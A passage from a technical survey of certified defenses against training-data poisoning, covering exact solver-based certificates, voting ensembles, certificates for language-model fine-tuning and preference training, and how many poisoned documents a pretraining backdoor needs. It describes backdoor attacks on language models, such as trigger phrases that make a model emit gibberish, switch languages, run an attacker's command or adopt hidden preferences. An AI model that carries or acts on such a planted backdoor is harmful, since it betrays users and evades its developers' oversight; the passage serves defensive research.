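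The full program was also much faster than the exact windows of three to seven steps, likely because it starts from known parameters and allows one flip in total, while every later window starts from wide intervals and allows a new flip. Seven-step windows gave a worse result than five-step ones, perhaps because more of their programs hit the one-hour time limit.

The linear approximation replaces products with straight-line bounds and lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. The second change causes nearly all of the widening. The full program still gave a width of 16.6 when only the products were approximated, but the width was 201.9 when only the yes-or-no variables were made fractional. Fractional variables let the attacker partly flip many labels instead of fully flipping one, which is impossible in a real attack.

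### Exact certification

Even exact limits on each parameter can leave some predictions uncertified, because the intervals allow combinations of parameter values that no single attack produces. Sosnin and colleagues avoid this problem in the exact method they published in February 2026. They add the test inputs to the optimization program, with a binary variable for each that records whether the model classifies it correctly, and use the solver to find the largest possible number of errors.

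Every solution the solver finds is an attack that would work. The solver also computes a bound on what any attack could achieve, and this bound is a valid certificate even if the solver stops early. When the best attack found reaches the bound, the bound is exact.

The experiments used a single linear layer and gave the solver one hour per problem. The training sets were Iris with 80 examples, Halfmoons with 100 and a diabetes dataset with 320. On the diabetes data, the attacker could shift 50 of the training labels by up to 0.5. The optimal attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.

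On Halfmoons, the solver proved its answer optimal only for budgets of fewer than six label flips. There are about 75 million ways to flip exactly five of 100 labels, and retraining such a small model takes little time. For up to about four flips, the researchers' search for attacks can sometimes prove optimality by trying every combination. The exact method therefore handles budgets only slightly larger than brute force can here, though brute force isn't possible when the attacker can also replace inputs with arbitrary values.

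Earlier incomplete methods, including AGT and MIBP-Cert, certified 0% accuracy in all of these settings. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, in which each poisoned example has more influence than in the earlier experiments. When the solver runs out of time, its certificate is at least as strong as those from the earlier methods.

Larger networks would need far more switches. A linear classifier with hinge loss needs one switch per example per training step, or 320 for four passes through the Iris data. AGT's power-use network, which has 50 hidden neurons, would need one per neuron per example per step, or about 100 million.

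### Skipping the steps: very wide networks

A different approach avoids following the training steps altogether. In a very wide network, each parameter moves so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of the parameters:

$$f(x,\theta)\approx f(x,\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Training such a network amounts to fitting a linear model whose features are the gradients at the initial parameters $\theta_0$. The result depends on the inputs only through the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs look to the network:

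$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x',\theta_0)$$

In the limit of infinite width, the approximation becomes exact and the kernel no longer depends on the random initial parameters. With a hinge loss and a penalty on large weights, the trained network is then equivalent to a support vector machine, a classifier whose solution can be described by a fixed set of conditions. A mixed-integer program can encode these conditions directly, so the program's size doesn't grow with the number of training steps.

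*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea, mainly to networks that classify linked items. Label flips are the easiest case because the kernel depends only on the inputs, so it stays fixed. If the attacker changes inputs, the method also has to bound the kernel's entries.

Real networks have finite width, so the kernel describes them only approximately. Sosnin and colleagues point out that the guarantees may therefore be incomplete. Without a bound on the approximation error, the guarantees may also be unsound, because a prediction certified for the idealized network could still change in the real one.

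### Making each vote cost more

DPA assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote. Suppose instead that a bound-propagation certificate proves that each model keeps its vote if its shard contains up to $m$ poisoned examples. The attacker then has to spend $m+1$ examples on every vote. If DPA alone gives a certified radius of $r_0$, overturning the prediction takes at least $r_0+1$ changed votes, so the new radius is

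$$r=(r_0+1)(m+1)-1$$

In the earlier example with 250 shards and a gap of 80 votes, DPA's radius is 40 if ties go to the winner. If every model can withstand two poisoned examples, the attacker needs $41\times3=123$ poisoned examples, and the radius rises to 122.

In practice, $m$ differs between models and between inputs, and the attacker will target the models that are easiest to change. A model without a certificate of its own counts as $m=0$, so the combined radius is never below DPA's. But both proofs must cover the same kinds of changes, because a certificate against slightly altered pixels adds nothing if the attacker can insert whole images.

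Mohgaonkar and colleagues achieved large gains of this kind for label flips but relied on the infinite-width description. AGT's bounds on ordinary networks are much looser.

### Why small shards work against AGT

Splitting the data strengthens the guarantee from voting but weakens the one from AGT. In the one-parameter example, the interval's width depends on the share of the batch that the attacker can change, so a model trained on a tenth of the data can withstand only about a tenth as many poisoned examples.

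Suppose AGT can certify a model when up to 0.2% of its training data is poisoned, whatever the size of the dataset. Suppose also that a developer has 10,000 examples, all the voting models agree, and ties go to the original winner.

| Shards | Examples per shard | Poisoned examples each model withstands | Radius from votes alone | Combined radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
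| 5 | 2,000 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| 20 | 500 | 1 | 10 | 21 |
| 50 | 200 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

AGT improves on the votes alone in every ensemble except the largest. But small ensembles do worse than a single certified model, because the attacker has to defeat only about half of the models, and each is trained on only a fraction of the data. AGT no longer helps once the ensemble is large enough to clearly beat the single model. Real models would also disagree more as their shards shrink.

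### One attack against many predictions

Certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could choose which data to poison separately for each test input, with the full budget each time, whereas a collective certificate assumes the attacker must use the same poisoned shards against all test inputs.

Suppose three models, each trained on its own shard, classify three images, and every image gets two correct votes. Models 1 and 2 are right about the first image, models 2 and 3 about the second, and models 1 and 3 about the third. An attacker who can poison one shard could overturn any one of these predictions, so the certified accuracy is zero. But poisoning model 1 leaves the second image with two correct votes, and poisoning either of the other models also leaves one image unaffected. At least one of the three predictions therefore survives any single attack, but which one depends on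 the shard that is poisoned.

The program that Chen and colleagues use for separate shards has one yes-or-no variable $A_j$ per shard, with at most $r$ of them equal to 1. Poisoning shard $j$ reduces the winner's lead over a given rival by $d_{ij}$ on input $i$. This number is 2 if the model voted for the winner, 1 if it voted for a third class, and 0 if it already voted for the rival. The solver looks for the choice of shards that overturns the most predictions, where a prediction falls if

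$$\sum_j A_j\,d_{ij}$$

exceeds the winner's lead over some rival, with the usual adjustment for ties.

On a dataset of electricity prices with 20 shards, separate certificates show that one insertion or deletion can change at most 142 of 10,000 predictions. The collective certificate lowers this bound to 85. The advantage tends to shrink as the attacker's budget grows, because an attacker who can poison many shards is more likely to find one combination of shards that overturns most of the vulnerable predictions.

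On CIFAR-10 with 50 shards and a budget of 10, Chen and colleagues raised the number of predictions guaranteed to be correct from 4,705 to 5,113 out of 10,000 by solving the test set in groups. Solving it all at once would be tighter in theory, but the solver ran out of time and only 4,848 predictions were guaranteed.

A collective certificate helps a developer who cares about the overall error rate, but not someone who needs to know whether one particular prediction is safe.

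### Ooi's combined program

Ooi, in *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, a thesis at Imperial College London, combines collective certificates with certificates for individual models. The program chooses how many poisoned examples $a_j$ to put into each shard, with a total of $r$. Model $j$ counts as lost for input $x_i$ only if $a_j$ exceeds $m_j(x_i)$, the number of poisoned examples it can withstand on that input. Prediction $i$ falls if the number of lost models exceeds $g_i$, its certified radius from the vote. The solver maximizes the number of fallen predictions:

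$$\max_{a}\;\sum_i\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_j\mathbb{1}[a_j>m_j(x_i)]>g_i\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_j a_j=r$$

The same program can handle Run-Off Election, which changes $g_i$, and Finite Aggregation, where a poisoned example reaches several models.

Ooi first tested the program without certificates for individual models. The table shows certified accuracy. The best collective result in each row comes from Run-Off Election with 16 models per shard, whose scores Ooi averaged before the vote.

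| Dataset | Shards | Budget | DPA, separate certificates | DPA, collective | Best collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.3% | 54.3% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20 | 19.5% | 24.0% | 33.9% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 300 | 77.2% | 80.9% | 83.8% |

The second row shows the thesis's headline gains of about 14 percentage points over DPA with separate certificates and almost 10 over the simple collective version (rounded down to 9 in the abstract). Part of the 14-point gain comes from Run-Off Election and the additional models, which raised the separate certificates from 19.5% to 27.4%. The collective calculation added the other 6.5 points.

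The printed formula can't produce these gains, because it counts every poisoned shard as a lost vote, whichever class the model had chosen. If all the $m_j$ are zero, every input loses exactly $r$ votes when $r$ shards are poisoned, and the result is the same as with separate certificates. The program behind the table must therefore also use the models' individual votes, as the thesis does in a worked example. To be sound with more than two classes, it has to count votes that move from a third class to the runner-up, as the program of Chen and colleagues does. The printed formula doesn't show whether the program behind the table does this.

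The results also cast doubt on the 47% that Rezaei and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 with 32 models per shard. With the same number of shards and the same budget, Ooi got 27.4% with 16 models per shard and 27.6% with 32, even with the run-off.

Larger groups of test images give stronger certificates, because one attack has to work against more images. For DPA on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 10, certified accuracy rose from 46.3% for single images to 50.5% for groups of 100 and 54.3% for groups of 400. Finite Aggregation has many more models, so Ooi could only use groups of 40 at this budget. Finite Aggregation then had lower certified accuracy than plain DPA, although it had been ahead when each image was certified separately.

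### Ensembles of AGT-certified models

Ooi then added AGT certificates for the individual models, but only on the small, artificial half-moons problem. The main measure was the share of predictions proved stable, whether right or wrong. With 20 simple models and a budget of 5, this share rose from 85% for DPA to 99% with AGT. Finite Aggregation without AGT reached 93%.

That comparison leaves out a single AGT-certified model trained on all the data. In another experiment, with 50,000 training points and a budget of 20, 93% of the single model's predictions were certified. The share fell to 87% when the same data was divided among five models, and to 82% with ten. The ensemble's certified accuracy exceeded the single model's only with 65 or more models. By then the AGT certificates for the individual models added almost nothing, so the ensemble was in effect plain DPA. The calculation with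 10,000 examples showed the same pattern.

When each model had its own 10,000 points, the certified share rose from 75% for one model to 87% for five and 89% for ten, but the ensemble of ten used ten times as much data as the single model.

AGT also lowered accuracy, because its bounds are tightest for simple models. Ooi tried combining one-layer models certified by AGT with ordinary three-layer models. The results below are for 20 models and a budget of 20.

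| Share of models certified by AGT | DPA: accuracy | DPA: certified predictions | Finite Aggregation: accuracy | Finite Aggregation: certified predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.7% | 95.1% | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 88.4% | 89.8% | 95.9% |
| 50% | 91.9% | 84.0% | 91.9% | 94.2% |
| 25% | 93.5% | 80.7% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| 0% | 93.5% | 81.3% | 94.9% | 94.5% |

With DPA, certifying every model adds about 14 points to the share of stable predictions and lowers accuracy by about four points. With Finite Aggregation, it adds only two points and lowers accuracy by six. Mixing certified and uncertified models doesn't avoid the tradeoff. A DPA ensemble with AGT certificates for a quarter of its models does no better on either measure than one with none.

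The certificates also take more training time. AGT has to run once for each budget tested, and Ooi estimates that each run takes about four times as long as ordinary training. Testing budgets of 5, 10, 15 and 20 therefore multiplies the training time by about 16. With these budgets, a model that can withstand 12 poisoned examples is certified for only 10. Testing more budgets gives finer results but takes longer.

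## Can voting certificates protect the fine-tuning of language models?

Developers usually adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means taking a model already trained on a huge amount of text and training it further on a smaller dataset, such as example conversations. Voting suits fine-tuning better than training from scratch, because every model in the ensemble can already process language, and each shard only has to provide enough data for the new task. But DPA's proof covers a single choice from a list of classes, whereas a language model generates whole responses.

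### Why generated text breaks the vote count

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, describe two reasons that DPA fails for text generation. First, a vote count for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are fixed. If poison changes the third token, the models continue from a different text, and the original votes for the tenth no longer apply. Second, there are too many possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token responses, so if each model wrote a full response and the ensemble voted on them, most responses would probably get a single vote.

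A simple solution to the first problem is to vote on every token and have all the models continue from the winner. Suppose the vote for each of the first ten tokens can withstand four poisoned examples. An attacker with four examples can't change the first token, so the text is still unchanged when the models vote on the second, and so on up to the tenth. The whole sequence can therefore withstand as many poisoned examples as its weakest vote can.

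### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. A response is stable if no attack within the budget can change any of its tokens. It is valid if no such attack can make the ensemble produce a particular harmful output. Many changes are harmless, such as starting a reply with "To" instead of "You", so validity is often the more useful guarantee.

Suppose 20 models vote on how to continue "Clean the counter with bleach and". The token "water" gets 12 votes, "soap" gets 6 and "ammonia", which makes a toxic gas with bleach, gets 2. If ties count against the defender, three poisoned examples can change the output by moving three votes from "water" to "soap", which ties them at 9. Making "ammonia" win takes five, because moving four votes from "water" to "ammonia" still leaves "water" ahead 8 to 6, while moving five ties them at 7. The output is therefore guaranteed to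 stay "water" with up to two poisoned examples, and guaranteed not to be "ammonia" with up to four.

Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which Ghitu and Wicker propose, counts the votes an attacker has to move in this way. The attack that moves the fewest votes always takes the next one from whichever token is ahead. If the votes were 9, 8 and 3, moving four from the leader to the third token would leave 5, 8 and 7, and the attack would fail, but moving two from each of the top two tokens would leave 7, 6 and 7, which is enough.

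The formula printed at the end of the algorithm contains a mistake. For the votes 12, 6 and 2 it gives 7, which is the number of votes "ammonia" ends up with. Only 5 votes are moved, because "ammonia" started with 2. The formula overstates the number of votes moved whenever some models already favor the harmful token.

To rule out a longer phrase, the developer gives the models the prompt and the first few tokens of the phrase, computes how many poisoned examples would force the next token, and repeats this for each position. Ghitu and Wicker use the smallest of these numbers. This is stricter than necessary, because an attacker has to force every token and therefore fails if even one needs more poisoned examples than the attacker has.

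The guarantee applies only to the exact tokens that the developer checks. If "mix bleach with ammonia" is ruled out, "combine ammonia and bleach" may still be possible. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, point out that an attacker may want the output to express a concept, such as an insult, in any words. Nobody can list every sentence that would express such a concept.

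### Phrases and conversations

Voting on every token is slow because all the models have to finish one token before any can start the next. TPA can instead have each model write several tokens on its own, then count votes for whole phrases. The same proof applies, with phrases in place of tokens. Longer phrases need fewer rounds of voting but split the votes more, since "2.3 g" and "2.3 grams" count as different answers.

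At the start of a response, the certificates in tests with five-token phrases were about as strong as those with single tokens, and they became stronger later in the response. Ghitu and Wicker found that the models agreed more because they tended to give the same stock refusals. High certified stability can therefore mean that every model is refusing to help.

Ghitu and Wicker adapt the collective certificate of Chen and colleagues, in which the attacker has to use the same poisoned shards for every input, to conversations. If a user replies "Are you sure?" to a harmful answer, the attack counts as successful only if the ensemble also answers that question wrongly.

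### Choosing tools

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for instance by sending an email or making a payment. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a model with about one billion parameters on 50,000 examples of tool calls, covering 150 tools. They divided the examples into 500 shards of 100 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

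The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The median radius was 249, close to the maximum of 250. As in DPA, the radius counts both inserted and deleted examples. It is the smallest number of these changes that might make an attack succeed, so this certifies the median prediction against 248 changes, or about 0.5% of the data.

They treated every other valid call as harmful, so ruling out all harmful calls amounts to showing that the choice can't change. DPA's ordinary count would give almost the same result, so this experiment doesn't show what TPA adds. The mistake in the formula also matters little here, because even the printed version requires at least 497 of the 500 models to agree for a radius of 249, and subtracting the missing votes would lower that radius by at most two.

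The 500 models agree surprisingly closely, given that each was fine-tuned on fewer examples than there are tools. They probably rely heavily on what the original model had already learned. An ensemble of 500 copies of the original model, without fine-tuning, would have the maximum radius for every prompt but only 40% accuracy. The models clearly learned something from fine-tuning, since accuracy rose to 67%, but the radius alone can't measure how much.

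The certificate assumes that the original model is clean. A backdoor planted in pretraining would be in all 500 models from the start, and all of them could vote for the attacker's choice.

Ghitu and Wicker don't report the accuracy of a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much the partition lowers accuracy. Running the models one after another on one GPU raised the time per response from 0.3 to 150 seconds. With enough GPUs to run them all in parallel, the time could fall back to 0.3 seconds.

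Training only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, because the models could share the computation in the first 13. But accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

### Preference training

Developers also train models on human preferences. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt to make the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Ghitu and Wicker applied it to three models with one to four billion parameters, using Anthropic's collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They divided the data into 20 shards.

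The table shows the range across the three models. A horizon is the average number of tokens that the method certifies from the start of a response. For validity, the harmful output is an unsafe response from the dataset. The method checks each token of that response assuming the ensemble has already produced the preceding ones.

| Certified property | Budget 1 | Budget 3 | Budget 5 | Budget 7 | Budget 9 |
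|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token stable, DPA | 86–95% | 66–83% | 45–70% | 27–59% | 10–46% |
| First token stable, with Run-Off Election | 100% | 99–100% | 91–96% | 73–85% | 42–62% |
| Stability horizon, DPA | 5.8–6.3 | 2.6–3.5 | 1.3–2.1 | 0.6–1.2 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Stability horizon, with Run-Off Election | 8.0–8.3 | 5.9–7.7 | 3.2–4.5 | 1.7–2.7 | 0.8–1.3 |
| First token valid, TPA | 100% | 99–100% | 96–99% | 66–83% | 26–55% |
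| Validity horizon, TPA | 20–25 | 19–24 | 18–22 | 13–15 | 8–9 |

Even one poisoned example limits the stable part of a response to about eight tokens, or roughly half a sentence. Ruling out one particular response is much easier.

With 20 shards, no certificate of this kind can cover more than nine poisoned examples, because ten could produce a tie.

Ghitu and Wicker report that, for validity at a budget of 9, the collective certificate certified the first token for 93% to 99% of prompts, compared with 26% to 55% for separate certificates. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table.

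For Gemma2-2B, one of the three models, separate certificates fail for 34% of first tokens at a budget of 7. Under the method's assumptions, seven well-chosen shards could force the harmful token on each of those prompts. An attacker who picked nine shards at random could still force it on more than half of those prompts on average, or about a fifth of all prompts. Some fixed set of nine shards must do at least as well as that average, so a valid collective certificate for these votes could not exceed about 80%, but the reported figure is 95.5%.

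A mistake in the optimization program may explain the difference. As printed, the program lets the attacker use only shards that already vote for the harmful token, although the proof describes the opposite. If the experiments used the printed condition, the attacker in the program had almost no power. The collective results for stability don't have this problem, and they differ little from the separate results.

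Ghitu and Wicker also conclude that supervised fine-tuning, the method they used for tool calls, is more secure than DPO. But the two experiments used different tasks and different numbers of shards (500 and 20), so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

### Random choices during generation

Language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. TPA's proof assumes that each model always casts the same vote on the same text. But in the preference experiments, Ghitu and Wicker sampled tokens at temperatures of 0.25 for stability and 0.15 for validity.

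Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%. At a temperature of 0.25, it still picks the second token about one time in six. A certificate computed from one set of votes may therefore not hold if the models vote again, even without an attack.

A developer can make each vote deterministic again by setting the temperature to zero or by fixing the random numbers in advance for every model, prompt and position. Ghitu and Wicker give the temperatures but don't describe a procedure for fixing the random numbers.

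### An attack far outside the certificate

Ghitu and Wicker also tested the 20-model ensembles against a real backdoor attack. They altered 10% of the preference data so that the phrase "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt would make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Starbucks. They compared each ensemble with a single model trained on all the data.

The attack was less successful against the ensemble in every case. At a temperature of 0.8, the trigger raised OLMo-1B's rate of mentioning Tesla by 49 percentage points for the single model and 6 for the ensemble. For Qwen1.5-4B and immigration, the increase was 41 points for the single model and 3 for the ensemble.

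This is a large improvement, but no certificate explains it, because with 10% of the data poisoned, practically every shard contains poison.

Each shard's model also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so the ensemble's members may have learned less, including less of the backdoor. Ruling this out would require evidence that the ensemble learned the intended preferences as well as the single model did. Ghitu and Wicker report only attack success and how little the attack changed responses to prompts without the trigger.

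### Dividing the words instead of the examples

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) lets text classifiers tolerate far more poisoned examples. It uses a hash to assign each word in the vocabulary to one of a few groups, then splits every training text by group. A separate classifier trains on each group's words from all the texts. *TextGuard* splits a new text the same way before the classifiers vote.

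As in feature partition aggregation, each trigger word can affect only one classifier, however many training texts contain it. With seven groups, a unanimous vote can withstand three different trigger words. Pei and colleagues also sort the words within each group by a number fixed for each word, so an attacker can't use word order as a trigger.

They tested the method with BERT, an early language model, on film reviews, toxic posts and news topics. The table shows certified accuracy against a one-word trigger.

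| Method | Texts poisoned | Film reviews | Toxic posts | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 1% | 0% | 12.4% | 0% |
| Bagging | 1% | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |
| TextGuard | 1% | 39.0% | 62.3% | 75.9% |
| DPA | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bagging | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TextGuard | 10% | 36.2% | 60.1% | 75.0% |

TextGuard's guarantee differs from DPA's, however. Its certificate compares training sets with and without the trigger words but leaves any changed labels in place. To measure certified accuracy, Pei and colleagues gave the attacker's label to a random 1% or 10% of the texts. A real attacker would choose which texts to relabel, and DPA's certificate covers that choice but TextGuard's doesn't.

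Longer triggers also weaken the guarantee. For toxic posts with seven groups and 10% of the texts poisoned, certified accuracy fell from 56% with one trigger word to 32% with two and 12% with three.

This method doesn't transfer to text generation. A classifier can often recognize a text's topic from a seventh of its words in the wrong order, but a model can't learn to write sentences from such fragments.

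### Bounds for preference training without an ensemble

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bounds the effect of flipped preferences on a single model. It assumes a log-linear model, in which fixed features describe each response and training adjusts only the weight of each feature.

Let $v$ be the difference between the features of the preferred response and those of the other. The DPO gradient for the pair is $-\beta(1-\sigma)v$, where $\beta$ is a fixed setting and $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the model already favors the preferred response. If an attacker swaps the two responses, the gradient becomes $\beta\sigma v$. The difference is

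$$\beta\sigma v+\beta(1-\sigma)v=\beta v$$

This doesn't depend on the model's current parameters, so the developer can calculate before training how much each flip could change the gradient. Yang and colleagues either remove the $K$ pairs whose flips could change the gradient most, where $K$ is the poisoning budget, or give such pairs less weight.

Training on the remaining pairs provably stays within a fixed distance of ordinary training on clean data, however many steps it takes. Unlike AGT, the proof uses the curvature of the loss, which pulls the parameters back toward the optimum.

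The distance is at most $\Delta/\mu$, where $\Delta$ limits the error in the gradient and $\mu$ measures the curvature in the flattest direction. This bound can be very large. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, 100 possible flips, 1,000 features and $\beta=0.1$, and every $v$ has the maximum length of 2. The general bound for $\Delta$ is then about 0.006, but $\mu$ can't exceed 0.00001, so the parameters could move by 600. A shift of a few units in the wrong direction would reverse many of the model's preferences. Penalizing large changes to the parameters increases the curvature but also moves the result away from ordinary DPO.

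The proof also assumes that the parameters stay within a limited region throughout training. It doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the features themselves.

All these certificates assume that the attacker poisons the data once, before training. A company that keeps updating its model from user feedback faces attackers who can watch the model and adapt. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, model this as a stream of examples, each poisoned with a fixed probability. The attacker sees the current parameters $\theta$ before choosing each poisoned example $z$. If $\ell(\theta)$ is the loss the attacker wants to increase and $\theta'$ stands for the parameters after the next update, the long-run average loss is at most

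$$C=\sup_{\theta,z}\big\{\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]+\ell(\theta)-\lambda(\theta)\big\}$$

for any suitable function $\lambda$. By the definition of $C$, the loss at each step is at most $C$ plus the current value of $\lambda$ minus its expected next value. When these limits are added up over many steps, the values of $\lambda$ cancel except for the first and last, which hardly affect the average.

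The hard part is finding a $\lambda$ that gives a useful bound. Bose and colleagues do this for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. They also trained a reward model, which scores a language model's responses, on ratings of helpfulness and correctness. But it was a linear model on fixed BERT features, and they leave deep networks to future work. Their bound assumes that honest users' data always comes from the same distribution. This could fail in a deployed system, where poison could change the model's answers and therefore the feedback honest users give.

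### When a whole source is corrupt

A developer may buy fine-tuning data from several suppliers, one of which could have corrupted all its data. DPA's hash would spread that supplier's examples over all the shards. The developer could instead make each supplier's data a separate shard, so that a corrupt supplier controls only one vote. But with four suppliers, even a unanimous vote can withstand only one corrupt supplier.

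Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a guarantee for this situation that holds when responses are sampled at random. Their method samples a response from one of $k$ models, chosen at random. It then computes how likely each model was to produce that response, and accepts it with probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest likelihoods divided by the average of all $k$. It abstains after $R$ rejections.

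In any round, the chance of producing a given response is the average of the $s$ smallest likelihoods, which can't exceed the average for the $s$ safest models. Over $R$ rounds, the risk of a harmful response is therefore at most $R$ times those models' average risk. Suppose three of five models each produce a harmful response one time in a million. With $s=3$ and $R=10$, the risk is at most one in 100,000, whatever the other two models do. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least three of the five.

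The guarantee holds only if the models assumed to be safe are already safe, and the method often abstains when those models would word their answers differently. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by identifying and excluding unsafe models.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, instead compare the models at every token. They fine-tune one "teacher" model on each source. In the simplest version, they give each possible next token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. They use the combined teachers to write new responses to all the training prompts and fine-tune a fresh "student" model on those responses, after which only the student has to run.

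Narang and colleagues tested the method against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. For example, a model instructed to love pandas writes sequences of numbers, and another model fine-tuned on those numbers starts to prefer pandas. Filters that look for suspicious words can't catch this. They used two sources of data, one with a hidden preference for pandas and one with a hidden preference for eagles. Both sources also taught the model to end its responses with a joke.

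In this test, the teachers could change a token's probability from its value in the original model only if they agreed on the direction, and then only by the smallest change any of them made. The student ended 86% of its responses with a joke, while its combined preference for the two animals rose by only about half a percentage point.

In another test, all four teachers learned to classify users' requests, but up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The students gave bad advice in 2 to 4 of 80 responses. They classified about 87% of the requests correctly, compared with 66% for the original model. When three teachers had learned to give bad advice and only three of the four had to agree, the combined teachers gave bad advice in 36 of 80 responses.

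Narang and colleagues compared their student with consensus sampling. When each source had taught its model to start responses with a different word, consensus sampling abstained on every request, while the student answered all of them and never used either word.

These results have no certificate, because the student is a new model trained on the teachers' combined output and no proof limits what it can learn from that text. The method also depends on the sources being independent, since one attacker posing as several companies could produce the agreement it requires. Narang and colleagues have not tested it against sources that design their data to get past the consensus rule.

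## Could either certificate cover the pretraining of a large model?

Pretraining is the stage most exposed to poisoning, because the text comes from a huge number of websites that the developer doesn't control. Whether a certificate could cover pretraining depends first on how many documents an attacker needs to poison.

### How much poison does an attack take?

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation, and the rest trained on half or twice that amount. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text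 as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage for a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The same was true in fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They also left open whether complex behavior takes more poisoned documents.

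Later work suggests that complex behavior takes more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues trained models to run an attacker's command when they saw a trigger, then post-trained them on clean data. With 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, a model with 4 billion parameters produced the command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even though one success in 32 attempts counted. With about 500,000 documents, the rate was 10% for the same trigger and 93% for one that occurs naturally in users' requests. So 250 documents may be closer to the minimum than to the number an attacker would typically need.

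It is unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose steeply between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the reverse for a different attack, which made models favor one company over another. After instruction tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

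Graf and colleagues also estimated how hard it is to poison training data through comments on web pages. They simulated comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran the results through the filters of an open training set. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, and the filters removed most of those, so an attempt on a random page would succeed about 0.13% of the time. Getting 250 poisoned documents into the data would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated commenting.

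Better filters may not solve the problem. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning data written by a model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom. They removed visible references to the preference, but models trained on the data still acquired it. None of 11 data-level defenses reliably stopped this, including having a second model rewrite every response and giving a filter a full description of the attack. Audits of the trained models sometimes detected it.

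A certificate doesn't depend on detecting poison, so attacks that are hard to spot are no harder to certify against. But the success of this attack depends on the percentage of poisoned data. In one test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, and in the main experiments all the data was poisoned. To cover 2,000 insertions in a set of 5,000, a vote would need at least 4,001 models, each trained on about one example.

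### What a vote would require

Suppose a developer wants a certificate against 250 inserted documents. In DPA, these can move 250 votes from the winner to the runner-up, which closes a gap of 500. To be safe from ties, the winner has to lead by 501, so the ensemble needs at least 501 models even if they all agree, and 835 if 80% vote for the winner and 20% for the runner-up. Ruling out only a particular harmful output, as Ghitu and Wicker do, doesn't lower the minimum, because an attacker who controls more than half of the models can force any output.

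If the training set has 15 trillion tokens, each of 501 models gets about 30 billion. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while the full set would suit one with 750 billion.

A scaling law gives a rough idea of what this costs in quality. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a language model's loss $L$ from its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

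$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The quantity $e^{-L}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct next tokens. As an illustration, the table applies the formula to one member of each ensemble.

| Models | Tokens per model | Parameters per model | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Most insertions a vote could cover |
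|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 trillion | 750 billion | 1.81 | 16% | 0 |
| 5 | 3 trillion | 150 billion | 1.89 | 15% | 2 |
| 25 | 600 billion | 30 billion | 2.01 | 13% | 12 |
| 101 | 149 billion | 7.4 billion | 2.18 | 11% | 50 |
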